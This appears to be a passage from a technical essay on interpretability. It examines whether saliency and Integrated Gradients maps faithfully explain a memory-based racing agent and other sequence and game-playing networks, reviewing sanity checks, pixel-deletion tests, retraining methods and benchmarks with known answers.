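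The blurred baseline favours edges, and a dark shadow on grey road has a strong edge. But a car's roofline is also an edge, so the blur alone doesn't explain why the highlights were on the lower half. Their position may well reflect the policy.

A separate row of maps traces the action at the last frame back to earlier frames, at half-second intervals. Pixels in those frames contributed to the action, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the agent uses them to infer where its opponents are and where they are going. The maps don't show what the memory stored, which could be an opponent's position, its speed, or just the fact that a car was nearby.

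Scores above zero on earlier frames are also unsurprising, because almost any recurrent network carries some trace of its past inputs, even before training. A more informative test would compare clips in which a rival has left the view by the last frame with clips in which it is still visible. If the agent uses memory to keep track of hidden cars, the rival's pixels in earlier frames should matter more in the clips where it has left the view.

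The network might also use memory to estimate a rival's speed by comparing two consecutive frames, which are a tenth of a second apart. The figure can't show both frames because it includes only every fifth one, at half-second intervals.

### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

To support their maps, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vasco and colleagues as evidence that pixels with high attributions are crucial to racing performance. That study tested a different kind of map on an agent with no recurrent memory.

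| | Solo agent (2024) | Race agent (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fastest lap, alone on the track | Race against 19 cars |
| Memory | Last few steering angles | Recurrent state of 512 numbers |
| Rear-view mirror | Visible | Masked |
| Attribution method | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
| Output explained | Centre of the steering curve | "Output action" |
| Test of the highlighted pixels | Black pixels, on the Monza track | None reported |

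Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse map by a fine one. The coarse map, Grad-CAM, comes from the last convolutional layer, the last layer that still keeps track of where things are in the image. In the solo agent this layer produces 512 grids of 4 by 4 numbers, and each grid records where some learned pattern appears. Let Aᵏ be the k-th grid and a the centre of the steering curve. Each grid gets a weight equal to the average slope of a over its 16 cells:

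wₖ = (1/16) Σᵢⱼ ∂a/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The coarse map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Each cell of L corresponds to a 16 by 16 block of the image. The fine map is the gradient of a with respect to each pixel, again with negative values removed. The product of L and the fine map is bright where an important block contains pixels with positive gradients. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced this combination for image classifiers, to show fine detail within the regions that matter for one class. The method has no baseline, and its scores don't add up to a change in the output.

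Keeping only positive values makes sense for a classifier, where a positive value is evidence for the class. For steering, positive values mark what pushes the car to one side and negative values mark what pushes it to the other, so these maps show only one direction.

Vasco and colleagues tested the maps by blacking out pixels while the agents drove. When the pixels were chosen at random at every step, the agents kept completing laps with up to 10% of the image black (about 410 pixels), but completed none at 20%. The researchers then blacked out the pixels that Guided Grad-CAM highlighted, which on average made up no more than 5% of the image. Performance dropped sharply, even though the agents could still complete laps with 10% of the image blacked out at random.

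The paper concludes that the highlighted pixels are vital for controlling the car. The test shows that these pixels have a strong joint effect, but part of that effect could come from how the method selects them. It picks pixels that raise the steering output when they get brighter. Blacking out each one therefore tends to lower the output, so the effects add up.

Suppose all pixels matter equally, and blacking out any one of them shifts the steering output by 0.001, up for some pixels and down for others. The 205 highlighted pixels all shift it in the same direction, for a total of 0.205. With 410 random pixels, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √410 × 0.001, or 0.02. Blacking out the highlighted pixels therefore has about ten times the effect, even though no pixel matters more than any other. It also pulls the car towards the same side at every step, while the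 errors from random pixels change direction. Vasco and colleagues themselves describe the change as an adversarial perturbation.

A fairer comparison would black out an equal number of unhighlighted pixels that also have positive slopes. They should be clustered like the highlighted pixels, because a solid black patch may hide a kerb that would still be recognisable under scattered black dots.

Guided Grad-CAM itself is also in doubt. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that the Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. The same was true of guided backpropagation, which normally supplies the fine map. Guided backpropagation removes negative slopes at every ReLU on the way back to the image, and its maps look much like the output of an edge detector. If the solo agent's maps mainly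 marked edges, the black-pixel test would show only that hiding edges is worse than hiding random pixels, which would be true of almost any driver.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of such tests depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. It is also unclear whether the criticism applies to the solo agent. Vasco and colleagues describe removing negative values from the finished gradient, but don't mention removing them at each layer. If they removed them only at the end, their fine map is an ordinary gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues found that both gradients and Grad-CAM respond to the trained weights.

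Even a flawless test of the solo agent's maps would only weakly support the Integrated Gradients maps of the race agent, which is a different network doing a different task. A direct test would blur the top-scoring pixels in the race agent's own images and count the places it loses, then repeat this with an equal number of other edge pixels.

### The rear-view mirror

The solo agent's maps also highlighted the rear-view mirror, which Vasco and colleagues took as a sign that the agent used it to locate itself. To test whether it needed the mirror, they trained new agents with that part of the image blacked out. Over five training runs and 500 laps at Monza, the new agents consistently beat the fastest human lap. The researchers concluded that the attention to the mirror was an artefact of end-to-end training on a track that never changes.

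This experiment shows that the mirror is unnecessary, but the first agent may still have used it. Suppose the mirror and the treeline both indicate how close the next bend is, with readings m and t, and the first agent's steering output is (m + t)/2. When both readings are 0.8, the output is 0.8. An agent trained without the mirror can learn to output t alone and drive identically. But if we hide the mirror from the first agent, setting m to 0, its output falls to 0.4. Half of the original output came from the mirror, so a map that highlighted the mirror would be correct.

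To learn whether the first agent used the mirror, we would have to change the mirror image without changing the network. The simplest way is to black out the mirror, but the agent might then steer badly just because the image is unfamiliar. Pasting in the mirror view from another part of the track would be better. If the agent then steered as though it were there, this would be good evidence that it used the mirror to locate itself.

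Lee and colleagues masked the mirror in their race agent's view to imitate a forward-facing camera. They cite an earlier result that the mirror isn't critical, but that result comes from solo laps. In a race, the mirror also shows the cars behind. Without it, the agent has little except memory for locating a car it has passed, so memory is probably more important to this agent than to one that can see behind.

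### Which memories matter?

The best evidence that the race agent needs memory also comes from retraining. A version trained without the recurrent layer never overtook another car, and one with a state of 128 numbers instead of 512 did noticeably worse than the full version. Lee and colleagues trained these versions for 5,000 epochs each, a quarter of the main agent's training, and raced them on a Tokyo expressway course.

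The recurrent layer clearly carries important information, but this experiment can't identify which frames that information comes from. The agent might mainly need the previous frame, which would reveal how fast a rival is moving, or a frame from two seconds ago, which shows a car that has since gone out of view. Removing the layer takes away both. Lee and colleagues mention both uses when they explain the failure, but their results don't separate them. One test would be to train an agent on stacks of two frames. If it could overtake, short-term motion would account for much of what the recurrent layer provides.

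More generally, comparing agents with and without memory mixes up how much memory a task demands with how well each network happens to train, according to *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025).

The racing result is extreme enough to make this a real possibility. The solo agent learned to drive very fast without recurrent memory, and the agent that raced other cars without memory could still see the car ahead. Perhaps it couldn't judge closing speeds, collected collision penalties early in training and learned to stay behind other cars. If so, its total failure partly reflects a habit from training and overstates how much each overtaking manoeuvre depends on memory.

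Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues test how much recent history an agent needs, without changing its trained policy. At every step, they rebuild the recurrent state from only the last m observations, with m between 1 and 64, and record how well the agent does. For the racing agent, 64 observations would cover 6.4 seconds. If it raced normally with m = 2, it would mostly be using short-term motion. If it needed m = 32, it would be relying on things it saw about three seconds earlier.

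Cutting off the history measures what a trained policy uses, which is also what an attribution map is about. One of their results shows how this differs from retraining. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the current observation contains nearly everything an agent needs, but trained agents did worse when they had only that observation, probably because they had learned to use the previous one too.

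Temporal Range, a measure proposed by the same researchers, is roughly the average age of the observations that affect the output, weighted by the size of their gradients. This average can hide that an agent uses recent and older frames for different purposes. Suppose the race agent gave a weight of 1 to the previous frame, for speed, and 0.2 to a frame 20 steps back, for a hidden car. The average age would be (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 20)/1.2, or about 4 steps, although nothing from 4 steps ago had any influence. A row of past-frame maps with a total under each would show the two separate uses.

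### Does the agent steer by the treeline?

The treeline reading depends heavily on the blurred baseline. Where bright sky meets dark trees along a level line, the 7 by 7 blur changes the closest row of pixels on each side by 3/7 of the contrast, the next row by 2/7 and the third by 1/7, and it leaves the rows beyond that unchanged. If the sky is one even colour, the maps can highlight only the three rows of sky nearest the trees, because all the sky above them scores exactly zero, whatever the policy does with it.

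The blur also affects the comparison between treelines and lane markings. Each pixel the agent receives covers about 30 by 17 pixels of the game's original picture. A marking 6 original pixels wide fills a fifth of that width, so it keeps about a fifth of its contrast when the image shrinks. The blur then removes 6/7 of what is left, so the marking differs from the baseline by about 0.17 of its original contrast, compared with 0.43 for the pixels next to the treeline. If both features started with equal contrast and the policy were equally sensitive to every pixel, the treeline pixels would still score 2.5 times as high as the marking.

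This doesn't refute the reading, since the agent also receives the shrunken image and a faint marking is harder to use. The solo agent's maps, which involve no blurred baseline, also give it some independent support. They highlighted the treeline and horizon on straights and nearby kerbs in chicanes. An edge detector would mark treelines and kerbs in both places, although kerbs fill more of the view in a tight bend. The skyline is also a usable landmark because the agents train and race on the same track.

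Vasco and colleagues also found that their agents couldn't complete a lap at a different time of day from the one they trained in. The agents may have relied on the sky, but the time of day changes the light on the road as well as the clouds. If lighting is the cause, a blurred baseline is a poor way to detect it, because blurring barely changes the brightness of large areas.

Engineers at the carmaker Xiaomi faced a similar question in *Discrete-WAM* (2026), which describes a transformer that plans a car's path. Several of its layers consistently gave high attention weights to the sky in the front camera's image. To see whether the sky mattered, the engineers hid the top third of that image and measured the error in the planned path.

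| Front image | Average path error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.770 |
| Top third hidden | 0.772 |
| Only the top third visible | 0.780 |

Hiding the top third increased the error by 2 millimetres. The engineers conclude that high attention to the sky is not direct evidence that the model uses the sky to drive. They suspect that the sky partly serves as an attention sink. A transformer's attention weights must add up to 1, so weight that isn't needed elsewhere can go to a smooth, stable region.

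However, in the last row of the table, only the top third of the front image was visible, which hid most of the road, and the error rose by just 1 centimetre. By the same reasoning, the road ahead would hardly matter either. The model still had side cameras, the car's own motion and navigation commands, which may be enough on ordinary stretches of road. A small change in average error doesn't show that the model ignores a hidden region when other inputs can fill in for that region.

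The attention-sink explanation doesn't apply to the racing agent, which has no attention weights. But the Xiaomi engineers tested whether hiding the sky changed the driving, and Lee and colleagues don't report a similar test for the treeline.

Integrated Gradients maps of another driving model suggest that the amount of highlighted background can vary without much effect on driving. In *TuringPAI* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues at the carmaker XPeng compared two versions of a model that plans a path from four successive frames. Their maps cover the last frame from each of seven cameras. Both versions highlighted similar objects, such as the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic light. The version that compresses its images more tended to have weaker scores on sky, buildings and vegetation, yet the accuracy of its planned paths was within 1.2% of the other version's. The researchers compared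 the maps by looking at examples, and the pattern varied between cameras.

The swap suggested for the mirror would also work for the treeline. We could take a frame from one straight and replace its skyline with one from another part of the track, leaving the road and the other cars untouched. If the agent uses the treeline as a landmark, it should start to turn or brake as it would at that other part of the track. If it only responds to strong contrast, the swap should have little effect on its driving.

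## Testing temporal maps where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which earlier frames the racing agent relies on, so nobody can tell whether its past-frame maps are right. Researchers get around this by building tasks in which they choose where to put the useful information.

The simplest case is a copying task, in which an agent sees a random colour at every step and has to name the one it saw k steps ago. No other frame reveals the answer, so an agent that always succeeds must be using that frame, and its map should be bright there. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained agents on such tasks with k set to 1, 3, 5 and 10. Their gradient-weighted average age of observations rose with k, as it should, though it tended to be too high for two of the four kinds of memory.

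To test maps for a classifier, designers usually fill a sequence with random noise and add a signal in a known window. If only the signal separates the classes and the network classifies accurately, the network has probably relied on the signal. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that generates such sequences and records where the signal is. Baer warns that this inference fails if the generator leaves other differences between the classes.

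Such leaks are easy to create. Suppose a designer starts with sequences of 100 noisy steps and adds 1 to 30 of the steps in one class and subtracts 1 from the same steps in the other. If the designer next subtracts each sequence's own average, the other 70 steps shift down by about 0.3 in the first class and up by about 0.3 in the second. A network can then classify accurately from steps that the answer key lists as irrelevant.

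Even without a leak, knowing which window of steps contains the signal lets us prove only some maps wrong. An accurate network must use some of the signal, so a map that is blank over the whole window is wrong. But a map that is blank over half the window may be right, because the network may be accurate without using that half. A map that is bright outside the window may also be right, because a trained network can respond to steps that don't help it.

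### Maps that favour late steps

In 2019, Ismail and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LSTMs. Each sequence had 100 measurements at 100 time steps, all random noise centred on zero. They added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other inside a box of chosen measurements and steps. The box covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100, depending on the data set. They trained networks to tell the classes apart and used the absolute gradient as the map.

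To score a map R for a sequence x, they used a weighted Jaccard similarity:

J = Σᵢ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) / Σᵢ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ)

The score is 1 if the map equals the absolute values of the sequence everywhere, and 0 if the two don't overlap.

| Network | Early box: accuracy, map score | Middle box: accuracy, map score | Late box: accuracy, map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
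| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The plain LSTM's early-box result is weak evidence about the maps. At 53.4% accuracy, the network was barely better than a coin toss, so it hadn't learned to use the early steps, and a map that was blank there would be correct. The middle-box result is much stronger evidence against the maps, because a network that is right 98.6% of the time must have used the box, yet its map scored 0.000.

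The scoring formula makes the maps look worse than they are, because it compares them with the whole sequence, including the noise. If the box spans every measurement for 30 steps, a map with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere scores only about 0.23. The formula also penalises faint maps. A map with 0.001 inside the box and 0 elsewhere marks exactly the right place, but its score rounds to 0.000. The example maps are therefore more informative than the score, and they were bright only in the last few steps. The same pattern appeared when an LSTM read images of handwritten digits one row at a time.

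Ismail and colleagues addressed this by changing the network. In a plain LSTM, information from an early step has to pass through every later state. With input-cell attention, the cell receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far. Let the rows of Xₜ be the inputs up to step t. A small network computes a matrix of weights Aₜ, in which each row sums to 1, and the cell receives AₜXₜ. This connects the last step directly to every input, so gradients can reach early inputs without fading.

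The new maps scored higher wherever the box was, and the network could now learn the early-box task. But the improvement was smaller than it looks in the table. A second measure adds up the map's absolute differences from the ideal map, with a perfect map scoring 0 and a blank one scoring 1. With middle boxes, the plain LSTM scored 1.003 and the modified one 0.891. When added to an LSTM that already had self-attention, the remedy raised the Jaccard score from 0.048 to 0.124 for early boxes but lowered it to 0.014 for middle ones.

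Input-cell attention also doesn't help explain an already trained policy, because it produces a different network and the improved map explains that network.

A test on brain scans gives better evidence that the plain LSTM's maps were wrong about the LSTM itself. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from a recording of the task followed by a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet over 70% of the top tenth of inputs on the LSTM's maps came from that period. Removing that top tenth cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest on the modified network's map cut it by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended more on inputs that its own map had ranked lower.

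These maps all used plain gradients, which can vanish when a memory saturates, even where Integrated Gradients would still assign credit. The 2019 results therefore don't show how well Integrated Gradients identifies early steps.

### The right time and the wrong feature

In the follow-up study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the time axis. They built 70 data sets by combining different signal layouts with seven kinds of background noise. In some data sets the box moved from one sequence to the next, and in others under 5% of the inputs carried any signal. They reported results only for networks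 above 95% accuracy, which avoids the early-box problem.

The methods, including Integrated Gradients, often found the right time steps but not the right measurements within them. If one measurement at a step scored highly, nearly all the others at that step did too. The architecture affected the results more than the choice of method did, and no method was clearly best. For LSTMs, removing the inputs that a map ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing inputs at random.

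To measure this, Ismail and colleagues weighted precision and recall by score. Precision is the share of the high-scoring inputs' total score that falls on inputs with signal. Recall is the share of the signal inputs' total score that comes from high-scoring inputs. This recall can overstate how much of the signal a map finds. If a map gives one signal input a score of 1 and another a score of 0, it misses half the signal, but its weighted recall is 1/(1 + 0), or 100%.

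They proposed a two-step remedy called temporal saliency rescaling:

1. Blank out one whole time step, recompute the map, and add up how much all its scores change. Repeat for every step.
2. At the steps that caused large changes, blank out one measurement at a time and again add up the changes in the map. Multiply each measurement's total by its step's total to get the final score.

For a temporal convolutional network with the box in the middle, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 for plain gradients to 0.399. With a moving box, it rose from 0.225 to 0.335. A perfect map would score 1, so most of the error remained. The new scores also measure how much the map changes, so they no longer add up to a change in the output.

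Video would require a lot of computation. If there are 32 frames of 12,288 numbers each and a tenth of the frames pass the first step, the second step needs about 39,000 new maps. Treating each frame as 64 square patches reduces that to about 205.

A visual policy may not have the same weakness. When an ordinary convolutional network processed a whole sequence as one image, its maps did separate the signal from the noise within a time step. The racing agent combines both designs, with convolutional layers for each frame and a recurrent layer across frames. Ismail and colleagues don't know the mathematical cause of the failure, so only a test on such a network would show whether its maps fail in the same way. Until someone runs one, the total score of a past frame is more trustworthy than the pattern of scores across its pixels.

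### What newer benchmarks add

In a more recent test of Integrated Gradients on a recurrent network, Jang and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit on artificial data in which the relevant points were known. Integrated Gradients scored 0.918 for precision but only 0.433 for recall, so most of the points it highlighted were relevant, but it found only some of the relevant points. ContraLSP, a specialised method, scored 0.970 for precision and 0.851 for recall.

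But ContraLSP did worse than Integrated Gradients when tested on the network's own behaviour. Removing its top-ranked points one by one changed the output by a total of 0.158, compared with 0.196 for Integrated Gradients. ContraLSP's higher recall may therefore mean that its maps match the data better than they match the network's behaviour.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, show how much a map's accuracy can depend on the network. They hid simple shapes, such as a pulse or a wave, in noisy sequences of 150 steps and trained two convolutional classifiers to tell apart shapes of different length or height. They scored the maps on a scale where a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On the same sequences, those with the longer wave, Integrated Gradients scored 0.166 for one classifier and 0.684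 for the other, although both classified at least 99.7% of the test sequences correctly.

The score fell to −0.101, worse than random, when the hidden shape was a long stretch at a raised level. Baer and colleagues observe that attribution methods tend to mark the points where the level changes. If the network detects the stretch by its edges, a map that marks only the edges is correct, but it scores poorly against an answer key that covers the whole stretch.

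Newer designs also vary the correct answer from one sequence to the next. In the forecasting test of *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), each sequence has four measurements, and a separate coin toss decides whether each one contains a signal that drives future values. A method therefore can't do well just by highlighting the same measurements every time. But like the older designs, the test compares the map with the signals the generator inserted, and a network may use something else.

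### Games with twins

Most of these tests involve classifiers or forecasters that read lists of numbers. POPGym Arcade, a suite of ten small games built by Wang and colleagues, provides known answers for policies that choose actions from images. Each game has a fully observable version and a partly observable one. The two versions have the same rules, rewards, actions and image size, and differ only in what the image shows.

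In BattleShip, for instance, the agent moves a cursor around a grid and fires at hidden ships. The fully observable version shows every past hit and miss, while its partially observable twin shows only the marker under the cursor, so the agent has to remember the rest.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a transformer, a gated recurrent unit and the LRU, a recurrent layer whose state changes linearly from step to step. They used five random seeds for each. Every network also had a skip connection, a route from the current image to the output that bypasses the memory, so an agent could act on the current image alone when that was enough.

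The comparison of racing agents with and without memory couldn't separate the value of remembering from memory's effect on training. With twins, Wang and colleagues can measure the two separately:

- The observability gap is the agent's return in the fully observable game minus its return in the twin.
- The memory bias is the return of an agent with memory minus that of an agent without it, both in the fully observable game.

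On the easy version of BattleShip, hiding the markers cut the return of an agent without memory from 0.70 to 0.20, but the return of an agent with the LRU only fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The LRU agent's observability gap was therefore 0.02 and its memory bias −0.01, so it remembered the markers with almost no loss of return. In easy Tetris with everything visible, the agent without memory averaged −0.23, while agents with each of the seven kinds of memory averaged about −0.99. Poor recall of hidden information can't explain this difference, because that version hides nothing.

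### Value smearing

In a fully observable game, the current image contains everything that affects future rewards. The ideal value estimate therefore depends on that image alone, so a correct map of an ideal agent would be blank on every earlier frame.

To compare trained agents with this ideal, Wang and colleagues use a measure called recall density. For a game that has reached step n, the share of frame t is

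δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

Here oₜ is the image at step t, Q(a) is the value estimate for action a at step n, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute slopes over all pixels. The sum over i covers every frame up to step n. If the slopes total 6 for the current frame and 1 for each of four earlier frames, the current frame's share is 60% and each earlier frame's is 10%. Wang and colleagues rescale each game's length to 1 and average these shares over many games, so the result doesn't depend on a few handpicked pictures.

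For an ideal agent, all of the density would fall on the last frame. In the trained agents, a substantial share fell on frames from the first two thirds of the game, in every game and with every kind of memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It occurred despite the skip connection. Unfinished training is an unlikely cause, because the returns of the agents they examined most closely had levelled off and varied little between seeds.

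Smearing also appeared with two other training algorithms. One of them, PPO, trains action probabilities directly, and smearing appeared in those too. This matters because smearing in the value estimates alone needn't affect which action the agent chooses. Smearing persisted in a pole-balancing game when the agent had to predict only the immediate reward, so the difficulty of estimating distant rewards can't be the whole explanation.

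Wang and colleagues suggest that the value estimates overfit to the games that the agent plays. Let p be a reading of the pole's angle from the current image, and m the memory's prediction of the same angle. If m always equals p during training, an estimate based on p and one based on (p + m)/2 have the same error, so training does not favor the one that ignores the past. The two estimates differ only when something unusual makes m differ from p.

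### Corrupting an old frame

A smeared gradient map could mean that the policy really depends on old frames, or the smearing could be a flaw in the map. To find out which, Wang and colleagues recorded games played by trained agents, added noise to a single past frame, reran the network on the recording, and tracked the estimated advantage of each action.

One noisy frame could change which action the agent preferred later in the game. In the pole-balancing game, it could still do so 50 and 100 steps later. Wang and colleagues call this recurrent state contamination, because the disturbance stays in the agent's memory after the noisy frame has gone.

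Noise leaves some doubt about the cause, since the image-processing layers may respond unusually to pictures unlike those in their training data. The researchers therefore also shuffled the first few frames of each game. Later estimates and actions still changed, even though every image was real and only the order was wrong. Shuffling also affected a transformer, which has no recurrent state.

These experiments replayed recordings, so the later images stayed the same whatever action the network now preferred. They show that old frames can change a decision, but they don't measure how much worse the agent would play. Shuffling the opening frames also creates impossible sequences, in which a pole may jump from one side to the other. A more realistic test would swap the histories of two real games that reach the same image by different routes. In a fully observable game, an ideal agent would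 act the same way after either history.

Even so, the experiments change how we should read the smeared maps, because a trained network may use frames that an ideal agent wouldn't need. If corrupting an old frame changes the action, a map that highlights old frames may accurately show a flawed policy. Rejecting the map because old frames can't matter in that game would discard evidence of the flaw.

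Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own pole-balancing agents. The observations that influenced the action were on average one or two steps old for a gated recurrent unit but about ten steps old for an LSTM. They take this to mean that the LSTM really relied on a longer history than the task required.

Recall density uses plain gradients, and Integrated Gradients could divide the credit differently. Suppose the response to the current frame has saturated, like the stored memory of a rival described earlier, so its slope is only about 0.0009, while an old frame has a weak but steady effect with a slope of 0.001. If both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the old frame gets 52% of the gradient but only 0.1% of the Integrated Gradients credit. In a network whose memory has saturated, Integrated Gradients could instead give old frames more credit than plain gradients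 do. Someone would have to repeat the twin experiments with Integrated Gradients to learn whether its maps are smeared too.

The racing agent needs memory because other cars can be out of view, so the task doesn't determine which past frames should be dark in its maps. Researchers could remove that need in a second version of the task by drawing the positions and speeds of all nearby cars in a corner of the image. If an agent trained on that version had equally bright past-frame maps, bright patches in the original agent's maps would be poor evidence that it uses memory to track hidden cars.

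## Removing pixels, retraining and randomising weights

We can check the racing agent's maps by altering the image and seeing whether the output changes as the map suggests, or by altering the network and seeing whether the map changes. We have to experiment on the agent itself because we can't build a known answer into its task now that it has finished training.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks the pixels by score, removes the highest-scoring ones a few at a time, and reruns the network after each step. If the map is accurate, the output should drop quickly. An insertion test starts with all pixels removed and restores them in the same order. The output should then climb quickly if the map is accurate. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko gave both tests their usual form in 2018. The result of each test is the area under the curve of output against the share of pixels removed or restored.

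A policy might brake with probability 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.1b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are each 1 when the corresponding image patch is visible and 0 when it is removed. A fourth patch, d, has no effect. Deleting the patches in the order a, b, c, d lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.275. Deleting them in the opposite order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, with an area of 0.725. For insertion the two areas swap, so the better order, a, b, c, d, gets 0.725.

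Deletion and insertion agree here because each patch affects the response independently. They disagree when either of two views of a rival is enough to make the policy brake. Deleting one view then changes nothing, but adding one to a blank image restores the full response, so the same correct map scores poorly on deletion and very well on insertion.

Details vary between studies. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes up to 90% of the image in 128 steps, starting with the lowest-scoring pixels, so a larger area under the curve is better in that study.

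*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) applies both tests to Integrated Gradients maps of networks that estimate an engine's remaining life from a window of sensor readings. The maps use a zero baseline and 24 steps. The deletion test zeroes up to 40% of the readings, starting with those with the largest absolute scores.

Deleted pixels are filled with the baseline value, zero, so deleting a reading that is already zero can't change the output. Integrated Gradients also gives that reading no score, so the test can't expose this blind spot. The ranking ignores signs, so the test can remove positive and negative contributions together, whose effects then cancel. For a driving policy's steering output, it is safer to delete the pixels that push left and those that push right in separate runs.

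### Retraining, or filling the gaps better

The main objection to these tests is that removing pixels creates images unlike any in training. The output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of what information the missing pixels held.

Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on an agent that plays the Atari game Frostbite, hiding the pixels under black or random values. Two of the maps came from covering small patches of the image, one with black and the other grey. The table gives the area under the curve for the agent's Q-value, where higher is better.

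| Map | Insertion, black filling | Insertion, random filling |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The black-patch map scores 11 times as high as random scores with black filling, but worse than random scores with random filling. The grey-patch map shows the reverse. Some of the agents gave the fully covered image a higher value than the real one. Integrated Gradients wasn't part of this comparison, but its baseline resembles a filling colour, so maps from a black baseline may have a similar advantage in tests that fill with black.

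Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy in 2019. Their method, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Remove the same share of top-scoring pixels, such as 30%, from each image.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

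The new network trains on images with pixels removed, so images with gaps are no longer unlike its training data. On three photograph datasets, Integrated Gradients did no better than ranking pixels at random. Averaging the squared scores from several noisy copies of each image, as Dunion and Albrecht did for their robot policy, worked much better.

However, ROAR measures how much useful information is left for a new network, not what the old network used. For example, a policy might brake for the car ahead and ignore its shadow. A correct map marks the car. Once the car is removed from every image, a new network can learn to brake for the shadow just as well, and the correct map fails the test. The new network can also learn to brake for the car-shaped hole left in the image.

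Retraining is also much harder for a policy than for a classifier. Comparing two kinds of map against random rankings at five levels of removal would take 15 trained agents, even without repeats. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so each new agent would see different parts of the track. Training the new networks to copy recorded actions would take less computation and keep the images the same, but it would show only what information the recorded drives contain.

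ROAD (Remove And Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and improves the method of filling in removed pixels. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. In a single row, three missing pixels between values of 0.2 and 1.0 would become roughly 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Filling the hole this way makes its outline much harder to detect.

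On a racing frame, such filling could turn a distant car into believable empty road. A car that covers a third of the image would instead leave a smooth smear that never appears in the game. I don't think any filling is neutral, so it makes sense to run the test with several and report each result. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot policies, replaces regions with background colour, black or a coarse mosaic, but its main results average over the three. Averaging would have hidden the reversal in the Frostbite table.

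### Scrambling the weights

In weight randomisation, the researcher keeps the image the same and replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down, computing a new map after each step. If the map still looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in the 2018 study that cast doubt on Guided Grad-CAM.

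The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. A map of a photographed bird still visibly showed the bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the maps were also similar by measures that ignored the signs of the scores. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

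The formula explains both results. Each score is the pixel's distance from the baseline times an average slope. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.9 is nine times as far from it as a pixel of brightness 0.1. Random weights produce random slopes, so the signs of the scores become meaningless. The brighter pixel still tends to have the larger absolute score, so the photograph remains visible in a map of absolute scores.

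With a blurred baseline, the distance between image and baseline is largest at edges, so even an untrained network's absolute scores will tend to trace them. Lee and colleagues could easily check for this in the racing agent by making the same maps from a copy with random weights. If the treeline and the outlines of cars stood out there too, their brightness in the published maps would be weak evidence about the trained policy.

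The similarity measures can also mislead. Huber and colleagues used rank correlation, a measure of local structure, and a comparison of edge directions. When they randomised the network's weights, maps from LIME hardly changed according to the edge comparison, but changed according to the other two measures. They attribute this discrepancy to the edge measure. LIME divides the image into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so its maps have the same hard edges whatever the scores are.

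Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noisy maps easily do well on this test, because noise never resembles the original map. They also showed that strong signals in the lower layers tend to stay influential after the layers above are randomised, so even a faithful map should keep part of its pattern. Passing the test therefore rules out only the crudest failures, and a map that changes less than expected isn't necessarily wrong. People can also train networks to produce misleading maps while keeping their outputs almost the same.

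### Results on game-playing agents

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their Atari maps in only one experiment, in which they had inserted the hint pixels themselves. Later researchers ran the tests in this section on agents without inserted hints, but seldom included Integrated Gradients.

Huber and colleagues tested five methods that cover or blur parts of the image, using 1,000 states per game from agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout from the last four frames. Most of the maps changed clearly when the researchers scrambled the weights. Maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, however, depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a value for each action.

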